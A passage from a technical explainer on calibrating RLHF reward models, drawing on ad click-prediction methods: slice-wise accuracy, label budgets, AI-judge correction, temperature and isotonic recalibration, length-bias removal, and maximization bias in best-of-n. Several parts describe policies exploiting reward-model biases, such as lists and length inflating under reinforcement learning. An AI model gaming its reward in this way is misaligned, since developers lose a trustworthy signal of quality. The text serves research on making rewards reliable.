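Accuracy can also fall without the reward model getting worse. Llama 2's annotators rated how much better the chosen response was, on four levels. The helpfulness reward model's accuracy was 80.7% on "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% and 60.9% on the next two levels, and 54.7% on the closest pairs. As the policy improved, more pairs were nearly tied. If the four levels are equally common, overall accuracy is 66.0%. If their shares change to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with the closest pairs most common, it falls to 61.7% with the same reward model. A baseline model's accuracy on the same pairs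 would fall too, so comparing with a baseline is as useful here as it is for clicks.

Each way of slicing the batch catches a different fault:

- **Policy version.** *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the reward model that best fits one policy's responses generally isn't the best fit for the next policy's. Unlimited data from the first policy wouldn't fix this if the model can't represent human preferences exactly.
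- **Prompt type and language.** Nie and colleagues' chatbot often answered Hindi messages in English, and their reward model was biased towards English responses to Hindi prompts. If Hindi made up 2% of pairs, a fall in accuracy there from 70% to 40% would lower the overall figure by only 0.6 points.
- **Length.** The useful quantity is the difference in length between the two responses, because a length bias affects which of them wins.
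- **Score range.** Slices should use the score gap. Nie and colleagues found that longer conversations got systematically lower scores, so sorting by raw score would partly sort by conversation length.

When a program can check the answers, a reward model's predictions can be compared with outcomes almost as often as ad click predictions can. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model on maths problems. The reward was another model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. They also checked all 25,600 answers against the answer key, which they did not use for training. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true success rate throughout the run, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the reward.

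A second run used only problems that the policy usually failed. The average reward in that run was 0.28 and the true success rate was 0.17, a calibration ratio of about 1.65. The same reward slightly underestimated the success rate on the full set of problems but greatly overestimated it on the hard ones.

### What the labels cost

Open-ended responses have no answer key, so people must supply the labels. To estimate an accuracy p to within d at 95% confidence takes about

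n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / d²

labels. With p at 70% and d at 1 percentage point, n is about 8,100. Fifty separate slices would need about 400,000 labels, more than twice as many as Bai and colleagues collected in total, and the developer would need them again for each new policy.

The same pair can count towards a language, a prompt type and a length slice, so five breakdowns into ten equal slices each would need about 81,000 pairs, not 400,000. Progressive validation further reduces the need for new labels, because training labels can also serve as test labels. Bai and colleagues' last phase brought in about 4,400 comparisons a week, enough to measure overall accuracy to within 1.4 points. If those comparisons were split evenly into 50 separate slices, each slice would have 88 pairs and a margin of error of almost 10 points. Llama 2's 1,000 test examples per batch give a margin of 2.8 points.

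A team that can accept a margin of 5 points needs only about 320 labels per slice. With 50 slices and a 95% threshold, it should still expect two or three false alarms per batch. Raising the threshold from about two standard errors to three reduces this to about one false alarm every seven batches.

Label noise can also hide real progress. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair. Further training raised a reward model's accuracy by about 4 points on pairs where all three agreed, but by at most 1.2 points on pairs with one randomly chosen label.

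Testing only on unanimous pairs makes the improvement easier to see, but it invalidates the calibration check. If 75% of people prefer one response, three random people will all agree 44% of the time, and in 96% of those cases they will choose the more popular response. A reward model that correctly predicts 75% will look badly underconfident on these pairs.

### Using AI judges to save labels

An AI judge can label every pair cheaply, but it has biases, and a larger sample makes its biased results look more convincing. If a judge overstates the reward model's accuracy by 2 points, 100,000 judgments will give a margin of error of only 0.3 points around that inflated estimate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that significance tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives. For many numerical measures of agreement, the risk was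 highest when judges and people agreed almost perfectly, so high agreement doesn't justify treating a judge's labels as human ones.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge with a small random sample of human labels:

estimate = λ · (judge's average on all pairs) + average of (human − λ · judge) on the human-labelled pairs.

The weight λ determines how much the estimate relies on the judge, and when λ is 0 the estimate doesn't use the judge at all. Suppose λ is 1 and the judge agrees with the reward model on 78% of 20,000 pairs. On 500 pairs that people also labelled, the judge agrees with the reward model 79% of the time and people agree with it 71% of the time. The judge's agreement rate is therefore 8 points too high on those pairs, and subtracting 8 points from 78% gives a corrected estimate of 70%.

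The alternative in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) is to use the human labels to estimate the judge's false positive and false negative rates and model its errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that corrected judge scores can be more precise than human labels alone, but only for some combinations of judge quality and true accuracy.

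The number of labels this saves depends on ρ, the correlation between the human and judge results. With many judgments and the best λ, the correction reduces the human labels needed by a fraction ρ². Arawjo recommends using a judge when ρ² is at least 0.4 and considers a judge with ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use. At a ρ² of 0.4, the correction would reduce 8,100 labels to about 4,800.

On preference data, ρ² may rarely reach 0.4. Suppose people split 75 to 25 on every pair, and the reward model picks the more popular response 90% of the time. Its accuracy against individual labels is then 70%. Even a judge that always picks the more popular response would have a ρ² of only 0.11, because most of the variation comes from people disagreeing. That judge would save about 900 of the 8,100 labels. Judges should help more with questions that have clearer answers, such as whether a response followed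 an instruction.

Each slice also needs its own correction. A judge that is too generous in English and too harsh in Hindi may need no correction on average, but its results for both languages will be wrong. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels. Meeting that minimum in 50 slices would take only 750 labels, but the margin of error in each slice would be about 23 points without a judge and 18 with one whose ρ² is 0.4. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends using the judge's expected accuracy in predicting human labels to calculate how many are needed before the study begins.

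### Labelling the pairs that matter most

Choosing which pairs to label can save far more labels when the aim is to compare two reward models. If both models pick the same winner, they are both right or both wrong, so labelling that pair can't change the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, labelling a random sample of about 380 of those disagreements measures the difference to within 1 percentage point. Doing this for 50 separate slices would take only about 19,000 labels.

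This shows which model is more accurate, but not whether either is accurate enough. Like any measure of pairwise accuracy, it also misses calibration errors. To measure those errors, a developer can label some kinds of pair more often than others, then weight each result by 1 divided by the pair's chance of selection, as Google does for the non-clicks it samples. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) studies how to choose such a sample. It uses votes from Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses, and reward model scores are among the features that predict the votes.

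Using the reward model's own confidence to choose what people check is risky. A confident error does the most damage in training on pairs with large gaps, which are also the pairs that seem to need few labels. If a developer labels only 1 in 100 of them, each error found counts as 100, and the estimate can jump from one batch to the next. Similarly, Anil and colleagues avoid very small sampling rates because the resulting large weights can make training unstable.

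## Correcting a model's probabilities after training

Monitoring often shows that predictions are too high or too low without showing why. McMahan and colleagues list several possible causes at Google, including wrong modelling assumptions, flaws in the learning algorithm and features that aren't available to the model. An ad platform can correct the predictions before it finds the cause. It fits a recalibration map, a function that takes the trained model's output and returns a number closer to the observed click rate.

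### One curve for every prediction

The simplest map that McMahan and colleagues describe is a power law:

τ(p) = γp^κ.

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, log τ = log γ + κ log p. The platform can therefore fit γ and κ with Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, on aggregated data. Suppose ads with a 1% prediction get clicked 1.2% of the time, and ads with a 10% prediction 9% of the time. The curve through both points has κ = 0.875 and γ = 0.675, and it lowers the first yarn shop's 15.3% to 13.1%.

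The relative correction in a power law can only rise or fall steadily as p grows, so no choice of γ and κ can correct predictions that are too low at both ends of the range and right in the middle. Isotonic regression is more flexible, because it assumes only that a higher prediction should never get a lower corrected value. Among the maps that obey this rule, it picks the one with the smallest weighted squared error. Suppose four equally large groups of ads have predictions of 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, and click rates of 1%, 5%, 3% and 9%. The middle two click rates are in the wrong order, so the method gives both groups their average, 4%. At Google, a piecewise-linear map of this kind significantly reduced the bias that the power law left at the high and low ends.

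Platt scaling works on log-odds instead:

logit(q) = a · logit(p) + b.

The factor a stretches or shrinks the model's confidence, and b shifts every prediction up or down. Temperature scaling drops b and writes a as 1/T, so a temperature T above 1 makes the model less confident. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which combines the verdicts of several AI judges, follows Platt scaling with beta calibration:

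logit(q) = a · log p − b · log(1 − p) + c.

This allows different corrections for a confident yes and a confident no. To avoid fitting noise with the extra flexibility, the method also penalizes any departure from a = b = 1 and c = 0, the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### Rescaling a reward model's score gaps

In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the log-odds are the score gap, so Platt scaling turns a gap Δ into aΔ + b. The shift b should be zero, because otherwise two identical responses would get a probability other than 50%. Beta calibration, which maps a probability p to q, has the same constraint. Swapping the two responses must turn q into 1 − q, and this holds for every p only if its parameters satisfy a = b and c = 0, which makes it temperature scaling too. Peng and colleagues nevertheless included a shift in the map they fitted for WildReward. A shift makes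 more sense for an AI judge that reads both responses in one prompt, since it can offset a bias towards the first or second position.

Suppose people choose the higher-scored response in 65% of pairs with a score gap of 1, where the model's prediction is 73%. The log-odds of 65% are 0.62, so the developer can correct this prediction by dividing every gap by a temperature of 1/0.62, or about 1.6. This also lowers the prediction at a gap of 2 from 88% to 78%, which the developer needs data from pairs with that gap to check. If people choose the higher-scored response in only 70% of those pairs, the correct temperature for them is about 2.4, and no single temperature fits both gaps. The developer could then fit an isotonic curve to the gaps, counting every pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* does when measuring calibration, so that the curve passes through 50% at a gap of zero.

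Fitting one number takes relatively few labels, but more than a handful. If the 65% comes from 1,000 pairs, the 95% range for the divisor is about 1.3 to 2.0. Questions with clearer answers need less data. Agnihotri and Kapoor recalibrated a model that estimates whether each step of a maths solution is correct, and 100 labels reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 7.3 points to 1.1. Because almost any model can reach a low ECE after recalibration, they compare recalibrated models by log loss and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between probability and outcome.

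The right temperature varies a great deal from one model and task to another:

- *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators. All were overconfident, and the best temperature ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama.
- *BALAR* (2026), a method that lets a language model ask questions before it answers, needed temperatures above 1 for every model on one benchmark and below 1 for every model on another.
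- *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) refitted a published model called Laya, which came with a stored temperature for each type of question. For one type the stored value was 0.10 and the software applied 0.50, but the new data called for 2.10.

A developer who copies a temperature from a paper, or from last year's reward model, may therefore make the probabilities worse.

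### What an increasing map can't change

Dividing every gap by 1.62 doesn't change which response has the higher score, and neither does applying any other strictly increasing function to the scores. Best-of-n therefore picks the same response as before. Under a KL penalty, dividing the gaps has the same effect as raising β.

*Safety-Flag* shows the same limit in a system that sends doubtful cases to people. When each model kept the half of the cases it was most confident about, its error rate on them was 7.4 to 13.5 percentage points lower than on a random half. Temperature scaling doesn't affect these gains because it doesn't change how the cases rank by confidence. It helps when someone sets the cut-off as a probability, such as "handle automatically anything above 90%".

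An increasing map can change who wins an ad auction, because bids multiply the predictions. In the yarn example, the first shop has the higher predicted CTR, but the second wins because it bids more. If the platform applies a power law with κ above about 1.22, the first shop wins instead. Reward models have no bids, so a single map helps them less than it helps an ad platform. They benefit mainly when rewards are compared with a threshold, added together or transformed, as in Wang and colleagues' work.

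A map also can't add information. On some of the next month's pairs, Nie and colleagues' reward models did barely better than guessing. If a model is right on 55% of pairs regardless of the gap, the best increasing map shrinks every gap to about 0.2, which makes the probabilities calibrated but almost useless for choosing between responses.

### Maps that depend on the advertiser or the country

A map that takes only the prediction as input also cannot correct the flat click model, which predicted 10% everywhere when the true rates were 5% on phones and 15% on computers. Every input is 10%, so every output is the same. A map that takes both the prediction and the device can subtract 0.75 from the log-odds on phones and add 0.46 on computers, which gives 5% and 15%.

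Advertising papers describe the device, the country or the advertiser as a field. Pan, Ao and colleagues (2020), in *Field-aware Calibration*, measure the error of a model across the values z of one field:

field error = Σ_z (n_z / n) · |predicted clicks − actual clicks| / actual clicks,

where n_z is the number of cases with value z. Their correction adds two functions and converts the sum to a probability:

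q = σ(η(l) + g(x)).

Here l is the original model's log-odds, η is an increasing curve made of 100 straight pieces, and g is a neural network that takes all the case's features as input. Pan and colleagues fitted both η and g on data the original model hadn't trained on, and tested them on later or held-out cases.

| Field error | No correction | Isotonic | Platt | Original model, trained further | Field-aware |
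|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults, by US state | 49.2% | 13.8% | 23.9% | 115.3% | 12.0% |
| Criteo ad clicks | 7.5% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 7.1% | 4.6% |
| Avazu ad clicks, by site | 12.9% | 18.6% | 15.2% | 11.2% | 10.9% |
| Insurance claims | 28.6% | 4.5% | 4.3% | 13.9% | 3.7% |
| Tencent ad clicks, by ad | 27.1% | 25.5% | 25.7% | 24.6% | 22.9% |

On the Avazu data, both single-curve maps increased the error. Pan and colleagues fitted them on two days of clicks and tested them on the next two, and they attribute such failures to shifts between the two periods. As expected, the maps left the AUC at 0.744, while the field-aware version raised it to 0.752.

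Some of that improvement has little to do with calibration. The network g is a second click model trained on newer data, and training the original model further on the same data did nearly as well on Avazu, but it made calibration much worse on loan defaults. A version of the correction in which g takes only the field as input did slightly better than the full version on the loan and Criteo data and clearly better on Avazu, at 8.8%. A developer with little data should probably start with that version.

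Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior Probability Matters*, go further and give each value of the field its own increasing curve. Their method, AdaCalib, sorts the cases for one advertised item by predicted probability and cuts them into equally large bins. In the bin that runs from b_k to b_(k+1), the corrected probability is

q = h_k + (h_(k+1) − h_k) · (p − b_k) / (b_(k+1) − b_k).

A small neural network computes each height h_k from the bin's observed response rate and number of responses. All items share this network, so data from other items can help calibrate an item with little data. AdaCalib also chooses the number of bins for each item, usually more for items with more responses. In practice it applies the formula to log-odds and adds a network like Pan and colleagues' g.

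On purchases at Alibaba, AdaCalib reduced the field error from 33.1% to 16.7%, compared with 23.3% for isotonic regression and 19.2% for Pan and colleagues' method. In a one-week live test against the previous calibration system, it raised the conversion rate by 5.05% and the value of goods sold by 5.47%. Better calibration may not explain all of this gain, because the full method can also change the ranking.

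A field-aware map can change the winner among several candidates only if the field differs between them. Ads competing for one search share a device and a country, just as responses to one prompt share a topic and a language. A separate temperature for coding prompts would correct exaggerated score gaps on those prompts, but best-of-n would still pick the same responses. The advertiser differs between ads and the length differs between responses, so maps that use those fields can change the winner.

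Fitting a separate map for each topic takes far more labels. With 100 pairs per topic, all at a gap of 1, and 65% agreement, the 95% range for a topic's divisor would run from about 0.9 to 4.4. A developer would do better to start every topic at the overall divisor and adjust each one only as evidence accumulates. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* does something similar by penalising departures from the map that changes nothing.

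### Building the correction into training

Anil and colleagues correct slices of the data while the click model trains, instead of fitting a map afterwards. They add a term for each slice S_k to the usual loss L:

Σ_i L(y_i, p_i) + Σ_k Σ_(i in S_k) [λ_k (y_i − p_i) − (α/2) λ_k²].

Training adjusts the model's weights to make this total small and adjusts each λ_k to make it large. For a fixed model, the best λ_k is e_k/α, where e_k is the average of y − p on the slice. Putting this back into the formula leaves a charge of

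n_k · e_k² / (2α),

where n_k is the number of cases in the slice. The charge depends on the slice's average error, so errors on individual ads can still cancel, and a smaller α enforces the constraint more strictly.

The slices can come from the training log or from separate data, such as randomised ad placements. They can depend on the model's predictions, because the system doesn't use the λ_k when it serves ads. With one slice for each range of predicted CTR, the variance of the bias across ranges fell by more than half.

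Google handles good ads in poor positions with slices that each hold high-CTR ads in one unusual place on the page. Constraining the model on these slices reduced the bias there and made retrained models more similar in how many ads they showed. It also let Google average half as many networks without making retraining less predictable. Individual predictions still varied between retrained models, but the variation had less effect on which ads appeared.

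Bias constraints could carry over to reward models if the developer orders the responses in each pair by a feature that could cause bias, such as length. If the order is random, the average prediction and the average outcome in a slice of coding pairs are both 50%, so e_k is zero however bad the model is. In a slice of pairs where one response is much longer, y would be 1 if people preferred the longer response, and p would be the model's probability that they do. The constraint then removes any average bias towards longer responses beyond people's own preference. But with only a few hundred pairs in a slice, e_k will be partly noise, and a strict constraint would fit the weights to that noise.

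### Undoing known sampling

Some errors in predicted probabilities come from the developer's own choices, and these need no fitting. Training on only a fraction w of the non-clicks, for example, inflates the predicted click rates. Google avoids this by reweighting the examples, while He, Pan and colleagues at Facebook corrected each prediction afterwards:

q = p / (p + (1 − p)/w).

The formula works because keeping a share w of the non-clicks multiplies the odds of a click by 1/w, so the correction multiplies the predicted odds by w. At w = 0.01, a prediction of 10% becomes 0.1 / (0.1 + 90), or about 0.1%, and the correction subtracts about 4.6 from the log-odds of every prediction.

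The same formula makes no sense for preference pairs. They have no rare outcome to keep, since the first response wins half the time when the order is random. Subtracting a constant from every reward gap would also give two identical responses a nonzero gap.

Preference datasets have their own sampling problem because developers often drop ties and weak preferences, as Bai and colleagues did with the weakest ones. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses. Forty strongly prefer A, 28 weakly prefer A, 22 weakly prefer B, and 10 strongly prefer B, so 68% prefer A overall. If the developer drops the weak preferences, 80% of the remaining people prefer A, and the model learns a reward gap of 1.4 instead of 0.75. It will be overconfident on ordinary pairs, and a test on held-out pairs won't reveal the problem if the developer filtered them the same way.

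The share who prefer A is a mixture:

P(A) = s · P(A | strong) + (1 − s) · P(A | weak),

where s is the share of people with a strong preference. Here it is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 56%, or 68%. Because s varies from pair to pair, no constant can undo the filter. But the developer can still record what the filter removed. If a dataset keeps one weak preference in five, each of them should count five times in the loss. If it keeps none, no weighting can bring them back, and the developer needs a new, unfiltered sample to fit a temperature.

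Developers also have to decide whether a model's probabilities should leave out ties or count each one as half a win. If 30% of votes are ties and A wins 70% of the rest, A's probability of winning is 70% under the first definition and its score is 64% under the second. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts AI judges' score differences into probabilities with a scale fitted only on human votes that weren't ties, then counts ties as 0.5 when it checks those probabilities. In its main test, seven of eight judges had an ECE below 6 points. The eighth, Qwen3.5-27B, was overconfident by about 10 points in every bin.

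### Removing a length trend from rewards

The best-known correction for reward models targets length and needs no new labels. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of the response's true reward and a bonus that depends only on its length. They collect many scored responses and fit a smooth curve t(length) to the scores, using a local regression that gives outliers less weight. The corrected gap is

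[r(A) − r(B)] − [t(length of A) − t(length of B)].

Suppose the curve is at 1.0 for responses of 1,000 characters and at 2.5 for responses of 2,000. If the longer response scores 3 and the shorter one scores 2, subtracting the curve leaves them at 0.5 and 1, so the shorter response now wins by 0.5 instead of losing by 1. A temperature can't change which response wins.

The method assumes that longer responses are no better on average, so it treats the whole trend as bias. If 0.6 of the 1.5-point difference reflects useful extra content, the long response should still score 0.1 higher. Developers can multiply the curve by a constant below 1 to soften the correction, but choosing that constant requires the kind of human judgments the method was meant to avoid.

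Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench. The best version of their correction, which applied a fixed length penalty before fitting the curve, raised the average benchmark score by 3.11 points. Four models got worse, by about a point at most. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

They also used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which uses an AI judge and adjusts for length, was 41.0% with the original scores, 48.4% with a fixed penalty per character and 50.5% with the fitted curve. The fixed penalty therefore achieved most of the gain. DPO also lowered the models' average score on eight standard benchmarks, but the drop was smaller with either correction.

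Lamparth and colleagues repeated the correction with five reward models and best-of-n. The average correlation between reward and length across all AlpacaEval responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On school maths problems, the same four preferred long answers more strongly than they had before the correction. The length-adjusted win rate improved in two cases and got worse in two, and accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points in one.

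A likely reason is that the curve compares raw scores across prompts, even though each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. If prompts that need long answers have high scores, the difference will look like length bias, and the correction will penalise long answers on every prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score and length before fitting would avoid this, and Lamparth and colleagues describe a version of such corrections that is unaffected by these constants.

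Fein and colleagues instead change the reward model's internal representation. They use a linear probe to find a direction that corresponds to a bias, then remove that direction. One test added statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers. A good reward model should favour high confidence only when the answer is correct. Before the intervention, the highest correlation between favoured confidence and correctness among the models tested was 0.35. The intervention doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B, which then had the highest of any model tested. In Lamparth and colleagues' best-of-n tests, the method improved results for four of five reward models.

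### Correcting scores with Chatbot Arena ratings

A length correction only fixes a bias that someone has already identified. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) instead start from which language model wrote the response. They found that reward models scored responses from some language models much higher than those models' Chatbot Arena ratings would justify. The overrated models had all gone through preference training, which may have taught them to produce the features that reward models overrate.

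Arena's Elo ratings imply an expected win rate for an overrated model O against a reference model R:

P(O) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400)).

CHARM searches for an offset Δ that makes the average of σ(s_O + Δ − s_R) over many prompts match this rate, where s_O and s_R are the two models' scores on a prompt. If the ratings imply 40% but s_O − s_R is 1.4 on every prompt, which implies 80%, then Δ is −1.8. Zhu and colleagues add Δ to the overrated model's scores, use the adjusted scores to relabel the winner in each of 20,000 response pairs, and train the reward model further on the relabeled pairs.

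Across five reward models, the average score on RM-Bench, a benchmark of subtle differences between responses, rose by 0.74 points. The model with the worst initial mismatch gained the most, 1.6 points, while the model with the smallest mismatch lost 0.3. Training on the same pairs without the offset changed the scores little for most models, but for one it produced the entire gain. Zhu and colleagues then used the corrected Skywork reward model to train a policy with DPO. The policy scored 74.5% on one measure of instruction following, compared with 72.3% when the original reward model chose the pairs and 72.1% before training.

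A separate offset for each of six kinds of prompt added another 0.9 points on RM-Bench. The mismatch was much larger for factual questions than for maths, so a single offset was too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

The offset also penalises everything typical of the overrated model, whether or not people like it. Before the correction, emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the winning responses as in the losing ones. Afterwards they appeared 0.6 times as often. Developers can't tell from the Elo ratings whether this is a correction or an overcorrection, because the ratings describe whole models rather than emojis. A policy still in training has no Elo rating, so developers can't compute an offset for it and have to rely on the retrained reward model to penalise the same faults in its responses.

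## Why the highest scores are overestimates

An ad platform acts on its highest predictions, and those are more likely to be too high than too low. An ad can rank first because people often click on it or because the model overrated it, and choosing the top ad favours both. The resulting overestimate is called maximization bias.

### Two ads with the same click rate

Fan, Si and Zhang (2022), in *Calibration Matters*, illustrate the bias with two ads that both have a true CTR of 0.5. A model estimates each ad separately and gets 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, so its estimate for either ad is right on average. The system then picks the ad with the higher estimate. At least one of the two estimates is 0.6 in three cases out of four, so the chosen ad's estimate averages

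0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55.

The chosen ad still gets clicked only half the time, so a platform that buys ad space for advertisers would bid 10% too much to show it.

The estimate for each ad is unbiased, but the model isn't calibrated, because only half of the showings with a prediction of 0.6 end in clicks. If the predictions accounted for the noise in the estimates, they would be 0.5 for both ads, and picking the higher one wouldn't cause an overestimate. Maximization bias is therefore a calibration error on the pool of candidates.

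Platforms can't easily fix this with an ordinary recalibration map, because they only have click data for ads that won earlier auctions. The model has to choose from a much larger set, including many ads that no user has seen.

### Estimating the noise by training twice

Fan and colleagues' correction needs no labels from the larger pool. It works like this:

1. Train the click model as usual.
2. Train it again on the same data, with a different random starting point and a different data order. A logistic regression would come out the same both times, so for that kind of model, resample the training data instead.
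3. Score an unlabelled sample of recent candidates with both models, in log-odds, and subtract each model's own average.
4. Take half the average squared difference between the two sets of scores. This estimates the variance due to noise.
5. Compute λ = 1 − (noise variance) / (variance of the first model's scores across candidates).
6. Replace each of the first model's log-odds l with λ · l + (1 − λ) · (average l).

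Suppose the predicted log-odds average −3 and have a variance of 1, of which 0.1 is noise. Then λ is 0.9, and an ad with log-odds of −1 moves to −1.2, which lowers its predicted CTR from 26.9% to 23.1%. Ads below the average move up. The ads stay in the same order, and the platform still runs only one model when it serves them.

The method assumes that features relate to clicks in the same way in the candidate pool as in the training data, and that the unlabelled sample resembles that pool. It also assumes that if the platform retrained the model many times, the results would be right on average, and that the candidates are independent of this particular model's errors. The supporting proof further assumes that the log-odds are roughly normally distributed.

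Fan and colleagues tested the correction on 15 million examples from Criteo's public ad data. To imitate a pool of weaker ads than those in the training data, they randomly dropped test cases, more often when a separate model predicted a click. The table gives the overestimate of the click rate, averaged over 40 runs, among the top-scoring 2% and 10% of cases.

| Other calibration method | Top 2%, without correction | Top 2%, with correction | Top 10%, without correction | Top 10%, with correction |
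|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.23% | −0.44% | 3.94% | −0.47% |
| Platt scaling | 1.60% | 0.86% | 1.80% | 0.91% |
| Isotonic regression | 1.62% | 0.87% | 1.75% | 0.85% |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression removed about half of the error. The correction brought the error closest to zero when used alone, but its results then varied much more between runs. The test's design also guaranteed that the relation between features and clicks stayed the same, which the correction assumes. This may not be true in a live auction, so the correction may work less well there.

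### The best of 16 responses

Best-of-n has the same problem. Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses to a prompt has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error, also with a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning response scores about 2.5.

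Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the true quality to expect from a response with a given score, when quality and error are independent and normally distributed:

expected quality = mean quality + (score − mean score) · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

The fraction plays the same role as λ in the ad correction. Here it is 1/2, so the winner's true quality averages 1.25. The fraction doesn't depend on n. With 1,000 responses, the winner scores about 4.6 and its true quality is about 2.3, so a larger n increases the overestimate but still gives a better response.

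Halving every score would remove the overestimate, which would help a developer judge whether the best response is good enough to send, or estimate how much best-of-16 will raise the win rate. But it wouldn't change which response scores highest, so the average quality of the selected responses would still be 0.52 below the 1.77 that a perfect scorer would achieve.

The ad correction suits best-of-n fairly well, because the policy doesn't change and sampling more responses takes little compute. A developer could train the reward model twice and compare the scores on a few thousand responses. Bradley–Terry scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so the developer should subtract each prompt's average score instead of the overall average.

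### When uncertainty can change the choice

Shrinkage can change which response ranks first if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose response A scores 2.5 with an error variance of 1, and response B scores 2.0 with an error variance of 0.25. Gao and colleagues' formula gives A an expected quality of 2.5 × 1/2, or 1.25, and B an expected quality of 2.0 × 1/1.25, or 1.6, so B is the better choice despite its lower score.

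To correct for overestimation, a developer needs an estimate of the error in each response's score. The usual approach is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores differ. Suppose three models give response A scores of 4, 1 and 1, and response B scores of 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7. A has the higher mean, 2.0 against 1.8. A pessimistic rule picks B, whether it takes the lowest score (1 against 1.7) or subtracts the standard deviation from the mean (0.6 against 1.7). Pessimistic rules always lower an uncertain score, unlike shrinkage, which moves it towards the average and so raises it if it is below average.

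Averaging the scores of an ensemble also cancels some of the error, but less when the models make the same mistakes. The next table continues the best-of-16 example, in which each model's error has a variance of 1.

| Scorer | Error variance left | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.0 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Mean of five, independent errors | 0.2 | 1.93 | 1.61 |
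| Mean of five, half the error variance shared | 0.6 | 2.23 | 1.40 |
| Mean of very many, half the error variance shared | 0.5 | 2.16 | 1.44 |
| Perfect scorer | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

If the models share half of their error variance, using many more than five adds almost nothing. Their disagreement reflects only the error they don't share, so a pessimistic rule based on it can't penalise the error they do share.

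*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured how much real reward models agree. The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each one five times on preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs. At the largest size, for example, accuracy on a summarisation task was 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

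Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. An ensemble of five models with the same pretraining reached 87.3%, and an ensemble of five with different pretraining reached 90%. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so these figures may be too high, but a separate language model also favoured the ensembles.

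Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging the models' scores, not from pessimistic rules that avoid responses on which the models disagree. The plain mean usually did about as well as any other rule, and taking the lowest score was generally worse. Pessimistic rules did slightly better only when the smaller reward models scored summaries.

Some errors remained in every ensemble. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data contained a list, and lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected responses. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble with five different pretrainings, about half of the policy's answers contained a list. Summaries became twice as long when the policy was rewarded for quality, and shorter and less specific when it was rewarded for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary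 between good and bad responses, but that far from the training data all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean approaches the one that would result from the average of all the reward models the training procedure could produce. The difference in true reward between the two policies shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of models. Growing the ensemble therefore removes the problem if that average is right, but if the models share a bias, the policy approaches the optimum for the biased reward.

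### Accuracy among high-scoring responses

Bai and colleagues looked at pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that their reward models became less accurate as the threshold rose. They give three possible reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Similar scores would lower accuracy even if the reward model were perfectly calibrated, as with Llama 2's nearly tied pairs, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that high scores are too high.

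The same caution applies to another of their results. Their final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons between responses from the earliest models, 70% when best-of-n had selected the responses, and 67% when the responses came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Better responses were harder to judge, but the model may also have been less confident about them.

Bai and colleagues saved versions of a policy during reinforcement learning, converted each version's reward score into Elo points, and had crowdworkers compare the versions. The reward model predicted a significantly larger improvement than the crowdworkers' choices showed.

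Some of this gap came from a difference in the conversations rather than from high scores. The predictions were based on single replies to conversations that other models had written, whereas the crowdworkers chatted with the policy from the start. Scoring the crowdworkers' own conversations removed a significant part of the gap. Adding up small score differences may also overstate preferences. If people prefer A to B and B to C 88% of the time, the two differences of 2 imply that they prefer A to C 98% of the time, but the true figure may be lower. Some of the overestimate probably came from optimising against the reward model, because a second reward model, trained on separate data, also gave lower scores late in similar runs.

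### When a higher score means a worse response

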